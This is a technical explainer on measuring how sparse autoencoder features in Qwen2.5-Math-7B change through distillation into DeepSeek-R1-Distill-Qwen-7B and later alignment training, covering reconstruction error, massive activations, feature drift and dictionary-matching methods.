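# How sparse autoencoder features change when a distilled reasoning model is aligned

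## The three models and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into thousands of directions, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Python code or mathematical notation. Researchers use features to describe how a model works and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. However, each set of features comes from one particular model, and developers keep training their models. They may teach a model to reason at length, then train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Whether researchers find that the features change in that last round of training depends heavily on what they measure.

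The question concerns three successive models. The pretrained model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The distilled model is the pretrained model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in this case reasoning written by a stronger model. The aligned model is the distilled model after more training on preferences or safety data. Published studies cover the training steps one at a time, and as of October 2026 none appears to follow one set of features through all three models.

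### From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an aligned model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a model with about seven billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from it, and the two models are a convenient pair for the first step.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on a great deal of worked mathematics before distillation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they continued pretraining the general Qwen2.5 model on a mathematical corpus of more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote part of that corpus. Features for step-by-step solutions may therefore predate distillation, so it makes sense to look for a feature in the pretrained model before crediting it to reasoning training.

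DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the distillation, which used only supervised fine-tuning. The model adjusted its weights to predict the text of finished examples token by token. Training passed two to three times over 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. At an average length of 5,355 tokens, one pass comes to roughly 4.3 billion tokens. An intermediate checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1, the company's large reasoning model, wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, although the samples are usually attributed to DeepSeek-R1 itself. The developers kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many come from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning chat model. The distilled model therefore learned some chat-assistant behavior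 along with reasoning, so a feature that changes in this step may be unrelated to reasoning.

"Aligned" here covers two kinds of training. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely, either through a separate reward model and reinforcement learning or by training directly on the pairs. Safety fine-tuning uses harmful prompts with refusals or other safe answers, or a reward for safe behaviour. DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of data on the large DeepSeek-R1. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage. The released distilled models had no such stage, so researchers have to train an aligned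 model themselves or find one that someone else has trained.

*DeepSeek-R1* also uses "alignment" in a different sense, to describe the effect of an experiment in which the developers continued training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a reward for keeping its reasoning in a single language. That experiment used a count of words in the target language, with no preference pairs or safety labels, and did not produce an aligned model in the sense above.

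"Base model" is a more ambiguous term. For the pair above, it means the pretrained model. But the table of distilled models in *DeepSeek-R1* has a "Base Model" column that includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) likewise uses the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT as its base model. In a study of safety training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, "base" could mean Qwen2.5-Math-7B or the distilled model itself. A claim that "base" features still work after alignment could therefore cover both distillation and alignment, or alignment alone. The term "parent model" avoids this ambiguity because it means the model from which a given training step started. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the parent of the distilled model, and the distilled model is the parent of the aligned one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own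 chat version, has the same parent as the distilled model but is not part of this sequence.

### Activations and how an SAE rebuilds them

All three models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text. Each layer adds to that vector the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. *From Weights to Features* (2026) calls this running sum by its standard name, the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one token after one layer is an activation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 entries.

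The distilled model has the same architecture and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) as its parent. The same text gives both models activations with the same number of dimensions at the same positions, so they can be compared directly. Chat templates can prevent this by adding tokens around the user's message. Tsatsos (2026) fed every model raw text for that reason in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a study that includes this model pair.

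Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to unrelated inputs, such as academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that mixes many neurons. These directions overlap, and researchers train an SAE to recover them.

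The SAE works on one activation z at a time. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature,

h = ReLU(Ez + b),

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b holds one offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. There are many more features than entries in z. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, for example, trained SAEs with 65,536 features, which at a width of 3,584 comes to about 18 features per entry. With so many features almost any activation could be rebuilt in a great number of ways, so the SAE needs a sparsity rule that leaves only a few features active. Four rules are common:

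- L1: the training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes small strengths to zero.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest strengths for each token (Galichin and colleagues used k = 100) and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK: the encoder keeps the largest strengths over a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so that some tokens use more features than others.
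- JumpReLU: each feature has its own learned threshold, and the encoder sets any strength below it to zero.

The decoder then adds the active features up again:

ẑ = c + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₘwₘ.

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, c is a constant vector, and ẑ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared distance between original and copy, plus the penalty if the SAE uses L1:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ).

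A larger sparsity penalty coefficient α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because k limits how many features can be active.

A feature therefore consists of the encoder's rule for when it is active and the direction it adds when active. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. After training, a researcher can freeze the SAE and apply it to another model's activations, which is called transfer.

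### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries and the dictionary has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The sparsity rule is TopK with k = 1, and a feature's strength is the dot product of its direction with the activation.

In the parent model, some input produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). Its dot products with A, B and C are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so only C is active, and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the activation exactly. A and B could also rebuild it together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but C is the sparser choice because it uses one feature instead of two and a total strength of 2 instead of 2.8.

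After further training, the same input produces the activation (1.3, 1.5). C is still the strongest feature, at 1.98. The copy is (1.188, 1.584), which differs from the activation by (0.112, −0.084). The squared error is about 0.02 and the squared length of the activation is 3.94, so the old dictionary misses about 0.5% of it. The standard measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), divides the squared error by the variance of the activations instead of the squared length.

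A measured error, such as half a per cent, can be judged only against a null comparison, the same measurement made where the model stayed the same. With an L1 penalty of α = 0.2, the best strength for the original activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.9 instead of 2, because the penalty shrinks the strength slightly. This shrinkage alone produces an error of 0.25% in a model that has not changed.

The new activation, (1.3, 1.5), also has more than one possible explanation. The direction of C may have rotated by 4 degrees. Alternatively, C may have stayed fixed while a new direction, (0.8, −0.6), was added at strength 0.14, which gives exactly the same activation. If the SAE can use two features, C at 1.875 and A at 0.175 also reconstruct the activation exactly, so it may be that only the strengths of these two existing features changed. These explanations can't be distinguished from a single activation.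 Over many activations, a reconstruction error that grows in proportion to the strength of C suggests a rotation, while an error that varies independently of C suggests a separate feature, old or new.

### Drift, rotation, and directions that come or go

Feature drift means that an existing feature is active at different times or at different strengths. If training moves (1.2, 1.6) to (1.8, 2.4), the strength of C rises from 2 to 3 and the reconstruction error stays at zero, so the change shows only in the record of feature activity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises that record by subtracting a feature's mean activation before training from its mean afterwards, and also tracks the share of examples on which the feature is active. *From Weights to Features* averages the absolute change instead. The change in the mean and the average absolute change can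 disagree. If C falls from 2 to 0 on algebra problems and rises from 0 to 2 on an equal number of coding problems, the change in the mean is zero and the average absolute change is 2. The absolute measure looks safer for studying what alignment does to features, since it detects a feature that moves to a new context.

Galichin and colleagues, whose paper coined the term "feature drift", count features instead. They take the features active at the same token in a pretrained model and a chat model, then divide the number active in both by the number active in at least one. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5 on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. An average over the whole dictionary can obscure such a change if it involves few features. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematical reasoning problems mainly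 shifted a small subset of its SAE features.

When a feature rotates, it remains in the model but its direction changes. If the direction turns by an angle θ and no other feature makes up the difference, the old direction misses a fraction sin²θ of the new one's squared length. That is 0.5% at 4 degrees, 3% at 10 degrees and 33% at 35 degrees. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful prompt turned by about 35 degrees between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. These directions are differences between averages, not SAE features, so 33% is not a forecast of a transferred SAE's error, because other features can make up part of the difference. A rotation also doesn't necessarily make a classifier fail. A linear classifier for harmful prompts, trained on the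 pretrained model, separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in the distilled one, with an AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.878 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

Finally, a direction can appear or disappear. Suppose the new model sometimes produces the activation (0.8, −0.6), which the parent never did. The closest match in the old dictionary is A at strength 0.8, which leaves 36% of the squared length unreconstructed. The error rises, but the activity record also changes, because A is now active on inputs where it used to be inactive. Someone who looked only at activity would call this drift. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues that, with a frozen SAE, any change in feature activity reflects a real change in the model. This is correct, but the old dictionary may have no feature for that change. A direction that disappears is easier to miss. If the new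 model never produces anything along B, B stays inactive and the reconstruction error need not rise.

A large reconstruction error does not show which change caused it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an FVU above 1 after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This means that the old dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately than simply using their mean would have. The paper concludes that fine-tuning altered the basis of the representation, but large rotations and new directions would both fit that result.

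To tell these changes apart, a researcher can train a second SAE on the new model and use cosine similarity to find each feature's closest match in the other dictionary. The average similarity of these closest matches is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). The table gives the expected result for each change, assuming that two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same dictionary, which real SAEs do not reliably do.

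| Change | Activity of the old features | Error of the old dictionary on the new model | Cosine with the closest feature in the other dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | changes | no rise | stays at 1 |
| Rotation by θ | slightly weaker for small θ | rises, by up to sin²θ | falls to about cos θ |
| New direction | may change in nearby old features | rises | low for the new feature |
| Lost direction | falls to zero for that feature | no rise | low for the old feature |

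A crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once, is another way to obtain the last two rows. It learns a separate direction for each feature in each model, so a feature that only one model uses should have a direction with almost zero length in the other.

All of these measurements describe what the activations contain, but the computation that produces the activations can change while the directions stay the same. To study that computation, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained small sparse networks to reproduce the difference between the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The networks have 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers, and each feature represents computation that only the distilled model performs. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can use the texts on which a feature is active to learn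 which inputs trigger the new computation, but not to determine whether the pretrained model already represented the same thing.

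## Measuring reconstruction error across models

The easiest way to check whether the old features still fit a model after more training is transfer, which needs only the parent model's SAE. If the error is much higher on the new model than on the parent, the new activations contain something that the old dictionary lacks. A small rise is harder to interpret, because the error also depends on the text, a few unusual tokens and the SAE's original accuracy.

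### Applying a frozen SAE to a second model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the parent model's activations at one layer, or download one, and freeze its weights.
2. Cut a text into tokens, feed the same tokens to the parent and the new model, and record both activations at every position.
3. Pass both sets of activations through the SAE, with the same scaling and the same excluded tokens as in its training.
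4. Compare three numbers between the models: the FVU, the number of active features, and the rise in next-token loss when reconstructions replace the activations.

Both models process the same fixed text instead of generating their own, even if one of them would never have produced it. Otherwise, differences in wording would add to the differences between the models.

The first number is

FVU = mean of ‖z − ẑ‖² / mean of ‖z − z̄‖²,

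where z̄ is the average activation and both means run over all tokens. Some papers give the variance explained instead, which is 1 − FVU.

Each model needs its own mean activation, z̄. If training adds the same vector to every activation, the variance stays the same, but the error can rise because the frozen SAE still uses the parent's constant c. Subtracting the difference between the two models' mean activations before applying the SAE shows how much of the rise comes from this uniform shift.

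The second number, L0, is the average number of features per token with a strength above zero. A TopK SAE keeps k features on practically every token of either model, so its L0 can't be used to detect a change. With an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, L0 can rise while FVU stays the same. The unchanged FVU is then misleading, because the SAE needs more features to reach the same accuracy.

The third number tests whether the errors matter to the model. The next-token loss, or cross-entropy (CE), is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, puts ẑ in place of z, lets the remaining layers finish, and computes

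ΔCE = CE with ẑ − CE with z.

The two models usually have different losses on the same text even without an SAE, so the comparison should use the two increases.

Many papers convert the increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (CE with zeros − CE with ẑ) / (CE with zeros − CE with z).

Replacing a whole activation with zeros raises the loss so much that this percentage is nearly always high, which makes the raw increase in loss from the SAE more informative. The chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct has a loss of 1.70 on general text, which rises to 10.37 when its layer 16 activations are replaced with zeros. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.13 would recover 95%, yet the probability of the correct token would typically fall by about a third. The SAE in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which serves four model families at once, increased the loss more than SAEs trained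 separately for each model, but still kept 93.8–98.8% of the separate SAEs' advantage over zeros.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Researchers posted the first SAE transfer experiments between pretrained and chat models on an online forum in 2024. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model, using general text. On Mistral-7B, the pretrained model's SAE gave almost the same loss in the chat model as an SAE trained on the chat model, although it used more features. Results for Qwen1.5 0.5B were similar. Transfer failed on Google's Gemma v1 2B, probably because the weights of its pretrained and chat versions differ much more than usual.

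Even where transfer worked, the SAEs reconstructed a few very large activations badly. These occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and newlines, and the researchers left them out of most measurements. They later trained the Mistral SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. It became about as accurate as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it also reconstructed the large activations well. Further training can therefore produce a working SAE for a new model with little training data, but that SAE can't replace the frozen one in a comparison, because the extra training may change the features whose fit the researcher wants to test.

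Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended these experiments to models fine-tuned for a particular subject. They compared Mistral-7B with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version trained on mathematics, and Gemma 2B with a version trained on Python code. Before applying any SAE, they computed the cosine between the two models' activations at each token. The average was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. The SAE then transferred much better in the Mistral pair:

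| Model | L0 | Loss | Loss with reconstructions | Increase | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.4 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 90.2 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2B | 53.6 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 84.7 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | 11.27 |

The cosine therefore predicted which SAE would transfer, but two pairs are very little evidence, and Kutsyk and colleagues call the link anecdotal. The pairs also differ in the number of fine-tuning rounds, with two for the Python model, which started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, and one for the mathematics model.

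The Mistral rows are more relevant to distillation. In these rows, the FVU rose by 10 percentage points and the SAE used about seven more features per token, but the increase in loss hardly changed. Most of the additional error seems to have little effect on the model's predictions, at least on this text. However, the text was the SAE's training data, not mathematics. The loss might have risen further on worked solutions, where the new training should matter most.

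The table also shows that FVU is a poor predictor of the increase in loss across model families. Gemma 2B's FVU is a tenth of Mistral-7B's, but its loss increases more than three times as much.

### A few very large activations can dominate the FVU

Large activations count most in the FVU because it averages squared distances. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models and found that a single direction often accounts for nearly all of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. The direction along which the activations vary most is the first principal component, or PC1. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

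FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1).

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the reported FVU is approximately 1 − w times the FVU outside PC1, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of this model's total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same architecture and comes from the same general Qwen2.5 model, so it may well have the same dominant direction. If it does, and distillation raises the error outside PC1 from 33% to 40%, the ordinary FVU would rise from about 0.037% to 0.045%, and the two values would look identical on a graph.

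Massive activations can also inflate the error if an SAE never learned to reconstruct them. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs whose developers had removed extreme activations from the training data. On Qwen3-8B-Base, one SAE at layer 7 had an FVU of 1.02 over all tokens and 0.24 without the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations. At layer 18, removing about the same share of tokens raised the FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. Each comparison used the same model, so the changes in FVU come entirely from the choice of tokens.

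Training can change which tokens have massive activations. In the 2024 forum experiments, these made up 0.05% of tokens in Qwen1.5 0.5B and 0.17% in its chat version. A jump in FVU after alignment could therefore come from a few more of these tokens, even if every other feature still fits.

Leaving out the first token is enough for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, it lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. A safer method is to remove PC1 from both the activations and the errors and compute

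FVU outside PC1 = mean of ‖P(z − ẑ)‖² / mean of ‖P(z − z̄)‖²,

where P deletes the component along PC1. If PC1 differs between the two models, P should delete both directions from both sets, so that the two values describe the same part of the space. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without PC1, which cut the error outside PC1 by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B. This would help here because small changes are easier to detect with a more accurate SAE.

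### Separating the text from the model

If a researcher measures the parent on web pages and the new model on conversations, a higher FVU for the new model could have two causes. Training may have changed the activations. An SAE trained on web pages may also reconstruct conversations less accurately, even for the parent, because it saw few of them in training. Separating the two effects requires measuring both models on both types of text.

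Galichin and colleagues made three of the four. They compared pretrained and chat versions of six models: Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion. In each model they chose layers at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. They trained their SAEs on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a collection made up largely of web text. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The FVU changed as follows:

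| | Web text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | starting point | about 5% higher |
| Chat model | not reported | a further 2–3% higher |

Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and their total of 7–8% fits both. From a starting FVU of 0.20, a rise of 8 points gives 0.28, while a relative rise of 8% gives 0.216. Either way, about two thirds of the rise came from the change from web text to chat text. Someone who had measured only the pretrained model on web text and the chat model on chat text would have attributed the whole rise to fine-tuning.

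The missing measurement, reconstruction error for the chat model on web text, would show whether the difference in error between models depends on the text. That dependence seems likely after safety training, which teaches a model to respond differently to harmful prompts and should have less effect on ordinary web pages. A comparison across distillation and alignment would need to run every model on at least general text, reasoning text and safety prompts.

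Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models to see how low the error could go. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse. This gap, too, reflects the training data as well as the model, since the chat SAEs were trained on conversations and the transferred ones on web text. An SAE trained on the pretrained model with chat text would have been a better reference.

Unlike the other models, the Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any rise in FVU for either the new text or the new model. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained many conversations. This is plausible, but the dominance of PC1 would produce the same flat result. Galichin and colleagues excluded the markers for the start and end of a text, which removes most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, but Delisle and Tan found that PC1 dominates in Qwen-2.5-7B even without the first token. The two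 teams used different layers and texts, so PC1 may have mattered less in Galichin and colleagues' data. Measuring the FVU outside PC1 would settle the question. Until someone reports it, the Qwen2.5 results are only weak evidence that chat training left the features intact.

### From low error to feature drift

Galichin and colleagues conclude from the low error that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. To test this, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens whose activations in the two versions had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios on these tokens.

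The Explained Ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat model with the distance between the two models:

ER = mean of ‖z_chat − ẑ_chat‖² / mean of ‖z_chat − z_pre‖²,

where z_pre is the pretrained model's activation at the same token. Despite the name, a lower value is better. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the pretrained activation was.

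This is real evidence that the old dictionary covers part of what changed. Take two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Their squared distance is 0.2. If the SAE could rebuild only a multiple of the pretrained activation, it would miss at least 0.19, and the ratio would be 0.95. (At lower cosines this ratio would be smaller, so the test is less strict there.)

However, a ratio of 0.5 means that the unexplained part is half as large as the entire change between the models, which is large enough that it could easily contain a new direction. Some of the error would exist without any fine-tuning. A null comparison can measure how much by using the SAE's error on the pretrained activations, at the same tokens, as the numerator. If that ratio is also 0.5, fine-tuning added no error. Galichin and colleagues don't report this ratio, and the FVU values can't replace it because they average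 over all tokens, of which only about one in seven was selected.

The other ratio, the Intersection Ratio, is the share of features active in either model that are active in both. With k = 100, a token on which the models share n features has a ratio of n / (200 − n). The reported range of 0.1 to 0.5 means the models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as feature drift.

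A TopK SAE ranks all the features and keeps the top 100, even if the 101st is almost as strong, so a tiny change in the activation can swap the 100th and 101st. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such swaps happen within a single model. Using five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small models, Li changed one active feature at one layer and recorded which features were then active at the next. Setting the feature to zero changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Even reducing its strength by a tenth changed the set in 19–25%.

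When one feature replaces another in the active set, the change also looks larger than it is, because the entering feature's strength jumps from zero to about the cutoff value. When zeroing a feature changed the active set, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in strengths. In SAEs that keep every positive strength, this share was 5%.

Li's results mean that the Intersection Ratio needs a null comparison, but they do not show that the low ratios are an artefact. In Li's experiment one swapped feature counted as a change, while Galichin and colleagues found that 33 to 82 of 100 features differed, on tokens chosen because the activations were far apart. One option for the null comparison is to train a copy of the pretrained model a little further on ordinary text and compute the ratio between the original and the copy, at tokens with the same cosine.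 Random noise of the same size would be a weaker test because it spreads over thousands of dimensions, while the change from fine-tuning can be far more concentrated. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, one direction accounted for 68–89% of the variance of the change at layer 7, depending on the task.

Weighting features by strength also helps. Suppose k = 2 and three features score 5, 1.02 and 1.00 in one model, and 5, 1.00 and 1.02 in the other. The active sets share one feature out of three, which gives an Intersection Ratio of 0.33. Counting inactive features as zero, the sum of the smaller strength for each feature divided by the sum of the larger is 5 / 7.04, or 0.71, which better reflects how little has changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* instead uses a threshold when linking features to particular tokens, counting a feature only where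 its strength is above 0.5.

The same problem affects a more dramatic result in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, where Gemma 3 1B IT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the cosine between the activations before and after training was 0.960, but the cosine between the two lists of feature strengths was only 0.557. The paper takes this gap as evidence of a large change that doesn't show up in the raw activations.

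For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.96 means a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08. Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 0.17 and 0.20 for two SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, from the same public collection as the paper's. The two measures have different denominators, so the comparison is rough, but the change in the model appears to be less than half the size of the SAE's own error. The collection's SAEs use JumpReLU, in which a feature's strength jumps from zero once it passes its threshold. Many small jumps could substantially lower the cosine between feature strengths. That cosine had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples, which fits this explanation but would also fit rapid early learning.

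On the other hand, the raw cosine may overstate how similar the activations are. If 90% of the squared length lies in a component that both activations share, an overall cosine of 0.96 leaves a cosine of only 0.6 for the rest. Removing the average activation and PC1 before computing the cosine would test for this. To find out how much the SAE adds to the difference, a researcher could shift the original activations by equally small amounts unrelated to the task and measure how far the cosine between feature strengths falls. The paper does not include this comparison, so the drop to 0.557 does not yet measure how much the features changed.

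### Changes that remain in the error

FVU can also stay low when alignment adds a completely new feature, if that feature is rare. Suppose alignment adds a direction that is active on one token in a thousand, where its squared strength equals the average variance of the activations. If the old dictionary misses it entirely, FVU rises by about 0.001. A refusal feature could easily be this rare in text with few harmful prompts. Measuring FVU separately on the prompts that alignment training targeted makes such a feature easier to find.

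A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more useful features. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had, on average, a much lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and fewer active features than SAEs trained on the original models. But the SAEs from the original models were far better at detecting machine-generated text.

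The residual, z − ẑ, is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) separates the part of this error that a linear function of the activation can predict from the part that it can't. The unpredictable part appeared to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, but it still caused a proportional share of the increase in loss. The model therefore uses information in both parts.

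Fine-tuning can also leave traces in an SAE's reconstruction error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether activations reveal that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. It trains separate detectors on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation and on the residual, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Detectors worked less well on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and the residual contained much of the lost evidence. Across ten model and SAE combinations from six model families, the detector trained on the residual did better than the one trained on the reconstruction. Differences in document length or vocabulary did not explain this.

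The result shows that a researcher who keeps only the feature strengths may throw away the evidence. But memorising a document is different from learning to refuse a request, so we can't conclude from it that the residual also contains the effects of alignment. For two models that read the same tokens, a useful check is to compare the actual change, z_new − z_parent, with the change in the reconstructions, ẑ_new − ẑ_parent. If they match closely, the old dictionary describes what training did. Otherwise, the rest of the change is in the residuals, and the next step is to train an SAE on the new model and look for features that the old dictionary lacks.

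## Measuring similarity between two feature sets

After training a second SAE on the aligned model, a researcher can compare its features with those of the parent model's SAE. A parent feature without a close match may have changed during alignment. But many features also go unmatched between two SAEs trained on the same activations, so the number of unmatched features is hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect from an unchanged model.

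### Closest matches and one-to-one matching

Let w₁, …, w_M be the M directions in the parent's dictionary and v₁, …, v_M the directions in the new one, all scaled to length 1. The cosine between two of them is their dot product, Cᵢⱼ = wᵢ · vⱼ. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the best match of each old feature and averages over all old features:

MMCS = (1/M) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

Several old features can have the same closest match, which can make two dictionaries look more alike than they are. Suppose the old features P and Q have these cosines with the new features X and Y:

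| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The old features P and Q are both closest to the new feature X, and the MMCS from old to new is 0.925. From new to old, X has a match at 0.95 but Y only at 0.30, so the average is 0.625. Someone who computed only the first value would miss that Y has no counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) makes the measure symmetric, which gives about 0.78 here. Reporting both values is better for a comparison across training, because a new feature lowers the new-to-old value and a lost feature lowers the old-to-new value.

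The alternative is to give every old feature its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing π with the largest total similarity:

π* = the π that maximises Σᵢ Cᵢ,π(ᵢ).

In the example, pairing P with X and Q with Y gives a total of 1.25, while the other pairing gives 1.00. The average after matching is therefore 0.625, which reflects the poor match between Q and Y. One-to-one matching takes much more computation than MMCS. Two dictionaries of 65,536 features have 4.3 billion cosines between them, and the matching algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. MMCS needs only the largest cosine in each row of the table, so it can process the table in blocks.

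The choice of method matters less in practice than the example suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared the two methods on SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The vast majority of features had the same cosine similarity under both methods.

Many papers also report the share of features that have a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. This threshold is loose, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. A feature that turned by 35 degrees, as Tsatsos's harmfulness direction did between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the distilled model, would still have a cosine of 0.82 and count as matched. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the share above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Using several thresholds helps separate features that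 rotated a little from features that have no counterpart.

The signed cosine is safer than its absolute value for studying alignment, where a direction that promotes refusal should not be paired with one that suppresses it. Feature strengths are never negative in the SAEs described here, so features with opposite directions push the activation in opposite ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses absolute values, so it counts two opposite directions as a perfect match.

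### Comparing encoders and activity

Matching features only by their decoder directions leaves out the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They called a feature "shared" if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, and an "orphan" otherwise. When the two runs matched a feature to different partners, the cosines were usually low in both.

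Some features are poor candidates for any match. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) took the dot product of each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction and found two clusters of scores, one near 1 and one near 0. They suspect that the features near 0 are training artefacts. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with a feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in another SAE, so a feature may lack a match because its own SAE learned it badly.

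Dead features, which are never active, can raise or lower the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Suppose a fifth of the features are dead and the others have an average best match of 0.90. If the two SAEs were trained from different seeds, the dead features may stay close to their random starting directions and have best matches of perhaps 0.07, which lowers MMCS to 0.73. If the second SAE instead started as a copy of the first and the dead features never moved, their best matches are 1 and MMCS rises to 0.92. Researchers should remove dead features before averaging and report how many there were.

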